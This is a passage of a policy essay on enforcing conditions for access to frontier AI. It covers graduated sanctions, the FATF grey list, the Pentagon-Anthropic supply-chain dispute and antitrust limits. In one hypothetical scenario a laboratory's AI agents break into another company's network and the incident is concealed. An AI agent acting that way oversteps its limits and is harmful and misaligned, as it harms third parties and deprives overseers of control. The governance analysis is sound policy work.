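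In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, also calls for coordinated verification. The report is not an official Chinese government position, but it suggests that well-connected people in China can discuss verification openly.

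The same report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A body that made such arrangements an entry condition would begin with few members. It could instead admit countries that promise to set up a reporting system within, say, two years, and help the poorer ones do it.

### Privileges for the founders

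The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a device before 1967, and it does not oblige them to accept safeguards. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and other members have complained for decades about how little they have done.

An AI agreement could cause the same resentment. Belfield concedes that the chip agreement would let some countries have a dangerous capability and forbid it to others, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent this. Countries that object may prefer the open membership China proposes for WAICO.

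Belfield argues in defence that American export controls already affect the whole world, and that under an agreement excluded countries would at least know how to join. This argument was strong when it appeared in 2024 but is somewhat weaker now that the United States reviews some chip sales to China case by case. A published route to membership would still be better than a licensing decision that Washington can reverse.

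Allies also have some power to resist American control of a joint project. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If the United States shut its allies out, they could in theory pool these strengths in their own project. Belfield doubts that they would, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China. The allies' threat to leave is therefore most useful before they join, for bargaining over terms such as guaranteed access to the models.

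Founders could make the arrangement fairer by accepting their own conditions. The United States has offered its civilian nuclear plants for IAEA inspection since 1980, although the treaty does not require it to. It did so partly to answer the complaint that safeguards burdened only other countries' industries. The offer excludes military sites, and the IAEA has inspected only a few of the plants. An equivalent offer for AI would open some American data centres to the agency's inspectors on the same terms as data centres in Saudi Arabia. It would also give the inspectors practice at the sites where most frontier training happens.

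## Suspending and excluding those who break the conditions

When an audit, inspection or incident report reveals a breach, someone has to decide how to respond. The most drastic response is to withdraw access entirely, but this is often the least credible threat.

### A ladder of responses

A provider whose only penalty is expulsion will ignore most breaches, because most are too small to justify it. A contract or a law can offer steps in between. Here is one possible ladder for a regulator or cloud company dealing with an AI developer:

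| Step | What happens | Evidence needed | Right of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The provider describes the suspected breach in writing | A credible sign, such as a late report or an employee's tip | A written answer, with access unchanged meanwhile |
| Deadline to correct | The developer gets, say, 30 days to fix the fault | A finding the developer can check for itself | It may dispute the finding or propose another repair |
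| Closer audit | Auditors come more often and see more | A missed deadline or a misleading answer | It may object to the scope |
| Reduced tier | The developer loses its riskiest permissions or its next chips | A confirmed breach that bears on those permissions | A reply before the decision, and a review by someone new |
| Suspension | Access stops until the developer meets stated terms | A confirmed serious breach, or signs of imminent danger | A hearing first, or within days in an emergency |
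| Exclusion | Access ends, with a date for reapplying | Proof of a deliberate or repeated serious breach, and reasons why lower steps would fail | A full hearing on disclosed evidence, then an outside appeal |

More severe sanctions need more proof because imposing them by mistake does more harm. In 2002 a jury convicted the audit firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing the investigation of Enron, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost all of Andersen's clients and staff had left.

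A provider need not try each lesser sanction in turn. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the provider should not have to wait 30 days for an answer, because the weights can't be recalled once they are published. American constitutional law also allows for urgent cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that a government must normally give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written rebuttal before it labels an organisation a security risk. It can act first only if it shows real urgency, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it.

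Those rules bind governments. A cloud company owes its customer only what their contract promises, so a developer that wants the right to a hearing has to negotiate it before signing.

### Why threats of exclusion are often empty

A cloud company that expels a large developer loses the rent on chips it may have bought for that developer. The developer's customers suffer too, although they did nothing wrong. A government that switches off a model used in hospitals will get the blame for cancelled appointments.

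Expelling a developer also makes it harder for the provider to see what the developer is doing. A suspended developer still has a reason to admit auditors, because it wants its access back, but an expelled one does not. North Korea similarly stopped answering to inspectors once it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exclusion works best against a party that can do little harm without the access, such as a developer with no other source of chips.

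All these problems are worst with the strongest developer, because it has the most customers, pays the most rent and can most easily find another provider. The government may also want its models. So q in the earlier arithmetic is probably lowest for the company whose breach could do the most damage.

American prosecutors faced this problem after Andersen's collapse left only four firms big enough to audit the largest companies. In 2005 one of the four, KPMG, admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters that had cost the government at least $2.5 billion. A conviction might have destroyed the firm. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution if KPMG paid $456 million, closed two parts of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor for three years. The attorney general explained that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and the national economy. On the ladder,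 KPMG's punishment was equivalent to a reduced tier and a closer audit. The penalty was real, but the other three firms could reasonably conclude that they were safe from anything worse.

### A leading laboratory hides an incident

Suppose a leading laboratory discovers in March that its agents have broken into another company's network, and tells nobody. In August an employee tells a regulator that can stop the laboratory's sales. By then 2,000 hospitals use the laboratory's model to draft discharge letters and check prescriptions, and several agencies use it to process benefit claims.

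Full exclusion would cut off all the hospitals, and each would have to find another model, test it on its own records and retrain its staff. When the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's products in March 2026, it allowed itself 180 days, and a small hospital is unlikely to be faster. A regulator that knows this will probably issue a warning or a fine instead.

A freeze on new models would let the hospitals keep using the model they have. The laboratory could not release a successor until it had handed over its records of the incident, repaired the fault and passed an audit. Its rivals would keep improving in the meantime, so the penalty would grow with every week of delay. Because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, a three-month freeze could leave the laboratory competing with a free model about as good as its own.

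The smaller penalty can also deter better. Suppose the laboratory would lose 40 from exclusion, as in the earlier example, and 15 from a freeze, and the chance of detection is 0.7. If officials would exclude the laboratory in only one in ten detected cases, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.1 × 40 = 2.8. If they would impose a freeze in six in ten, it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 15 = 6.3. A laboratory that expects to lose 5 by reporting honestly would then report if it feared a freeze, but conceal if it faced only the threat of exclusion. For exclusion to deter as much as the freeze, officials would have to be willing to impose it in 22.5 percent of detected cases.

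The laboratory could evade a freeze by releasing a stronger model and calling it an update. To prevent this, the rule might allow security fixes but forbid any change that raises scores on agreed capability tests. It should also cover new models that the laboratory uses internally, which are much harder for outsiders to notice than publicly launched ones.

A freeze would leave the hospitals' model running even if the model itself is dangerous. In that case, the regulator could switch off the risky functions, such as acting on other networks, and let the model keep drafting letters. If that weren't enough, the regulator could set a date for withdrawing the model so that hospitals had time to prepare.

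The regulator would still need the power to exclude a laboratory that ignored the freeze. Officials would probably be more willing to use that power in such a case, because open defiance is easy to prove and hard to excuse.

### The grey list

Governments have used graded sanctions on one another for decades to fight money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards that about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. Officials from other countries evaluate each member's compliance roughly once a decade. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The country commits to an action plan with deadlines, and a team visits to check the results before the FATF takes it off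 the list.

The FATF can blacklist a country that won't cooperate. It then asks other governments to apply extra checks and countermeasures, and some banks stop dealing with the country. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 jurisdictions and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea. Myanmar moved from the grey list to the blacklist in October 2022.

Grey-listing does not formally restrict transactions, as Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) point out in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* It does damage because banks drop customers in listed countries to save the cost of checking them, and investors use the list as a quick guide to risk. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country went on the list. The estimate uses data from 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000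 and 2017, and a machine-learning method called lasso to choose which other influences on investment to control for.

That is a very large effect, and earlier studies found smaller ones or none. Kida and Paetzold cite work by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found that the rest of the world sent 7 to 10 percent fewer payments to a listed country. Countries with weak controls often have other troubles that scare investors, and no statistical method is certain to separate the effects of them all. Timing also complicates the estimates, because money began to leave a few quarters before the announcement and inflows partly recovered after the first shock.

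Fear of being greylisted may matter as much as the greylisting itself. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that businesses and civil-society groups have used the threat of economic harm to press their governments to comply.

The FATF's listing model is attractive for AI because the FATF loses no business of its own when it lists a country, and the country remains under inspection. A regulator could publish a similar list of developers under closer monitoring, with the faults each had agreed to fix. Insurers, cloud companies and hospitals could then decide how much the listing mattered to them. But the regulator could not control how strongly they reacted. When banks leave a listed country, for example, its honest businesses lose their services too.

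Critics complain that the FATF is harder on weak countries. None of the 19 countries on the grey list in February 2021 belonged to the G20. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but never listed it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia when Ukraine asked it to. However, two G20 members, Turkey and South Africa, have spent time on the grey list since February 2021, and Iceland was on it for a year. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, other rich countries and countries with large financial sectors, and gave the poorest countries two years to improve.

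An AI regulator would face the same temptation to list a start-up and spare the market leader. It could commit in advance to a rule, such as listing any developer that misses two deadlines.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Exclusion can also punish a company for refusing a condition, rather than for breaking one it accepted. Anthropic began its dispute with the Pentagon as the access provider. The Pentagon had been using its Claude models under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

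On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed days later, under two laws.

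The government holds that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes an appeals judge as saying that officials reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a military supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

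Anthropic replies that Claude is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The company says it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. It had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Two courts have reached opposite results, each under a different law. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in her case allows a designation only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and she found no sign that officials had considered any. The only risk assessment came from the official who was negotiating the contract.

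On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the security concern. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

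For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would rehear the case.

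The Pentagon is free to buy its AI elsewhere when it can't agree on terms with a supplier, but the February orders also tried to take away Anthropic's other customers. Using the same label for a saboteur and a supplier that refuses terms makes the penalty unpredictable, so it deters real breaches less. A company that fears punishment for disagreeing may also be slower to show the government its records.

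The government also had trouble doing without the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos. Lin took such dealings as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The dealings also fit the simpler explanation that it is hard to keep excluding a leading developer.

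The designation had no end date. As RUSI notes, Trump said after a G7 meeting in June that Anthropic was no longer a security threat, but the designation stayed in force. If the government had stated conditions for lifting the designation, his remark would have had some practical effect. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill in Congress in July that would have stopped officials from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

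### When competitors enforce the rules

Developers could try to police one another by agreeing not to deal with a company or by expelling it from a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Antitrust law limits both, since competitors can use shared rules to restrain competition. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private party that wins a case can collect three times its losses.

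On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

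The subscribers' case looks difficult, because executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. A signed pact to delay releases, or to cut off any developer that refused to delay, would give the subscribers much better evidence.

Expelling a member is not automatically illegal. In 1978 a buying cooperative, Northwest Wholesale Stationers, expelled an office-supply dealer without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that the dealer had to show more, such as that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Frontier developers acting together might well have such power or control. In 1963 the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without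 giving him reasons or a hearing. A fair procedure would therefore help the Forum in court.

Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect a cartel presented as a safety agreement. Guidance can distinguish useful cooperation, such as warning a rival about a jailbreak, from agreements on prices or release dates. The federal antitrust agencies published similar guidance in 2014 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

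But guidance only covers what the agencies will do. It would not have stopped the subscribers from suing, so a company that mainly fears private lawsuits has a fair argument for a narrow exemption. Developers could avoid much of the problem by leaving enforcement to someone else. If a regulator sets the rule and decides who has broken it, competitors don't have to agree on whom to punish.

### Who should decide

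A regulator can act fastest and examine secret evidence, but it may want something from the company it is judging. At the Pentagon, the same official bargained with Anthropic and assessed how dangerous it was. Separating those jobs would be a simple safeguard.

Courts are more independent, though their speed varies. Anthropic sued on 9 March and obtained a temporary order from Lin within 17 days, but the two main rulings took more than five months. Judges also hesitate to overrule officials on security. In April the Washington court refused to pause the designation, contrasting military needs with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

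Members of a body understand its rules and suffer if others break them. But their votes on whether to suspend or exclude a member are also the easiest to distort, because rivals gain when a competitor leaves and friends protect one another. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) decides by consensus, so a few members can keep a powerful country off its blacklist.

An independent panel avoids some of these conflicts. In December 2019 the World Anti-Doping Agency banned Russia from major sporting events for four years over manipulated laboratory data. Russia disputed the ban, and a year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport confirmed the breach but halved the penalty. Athletes with no link to the cheating could still compete as neutrals, which spared bystanders much as letting hospitals keep their existing model would. But a year is a long time to wait for a ruling when AI changes so quickly,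 and a panel would need technical experts whom neither side employs.

Different bodies should probably decide on suspension and exclusion. A regulator could handle everything up to and including suspension, but a suspension would lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel confirmed it. Only the panel could exclude a developer, and the developer could then appeal to a court. A suspension could stay in force during an appeal, because a mistaken one does little permanent damage. An exclusion should normally take effect only after the court rules, unless the developer's continued access is dangerous.
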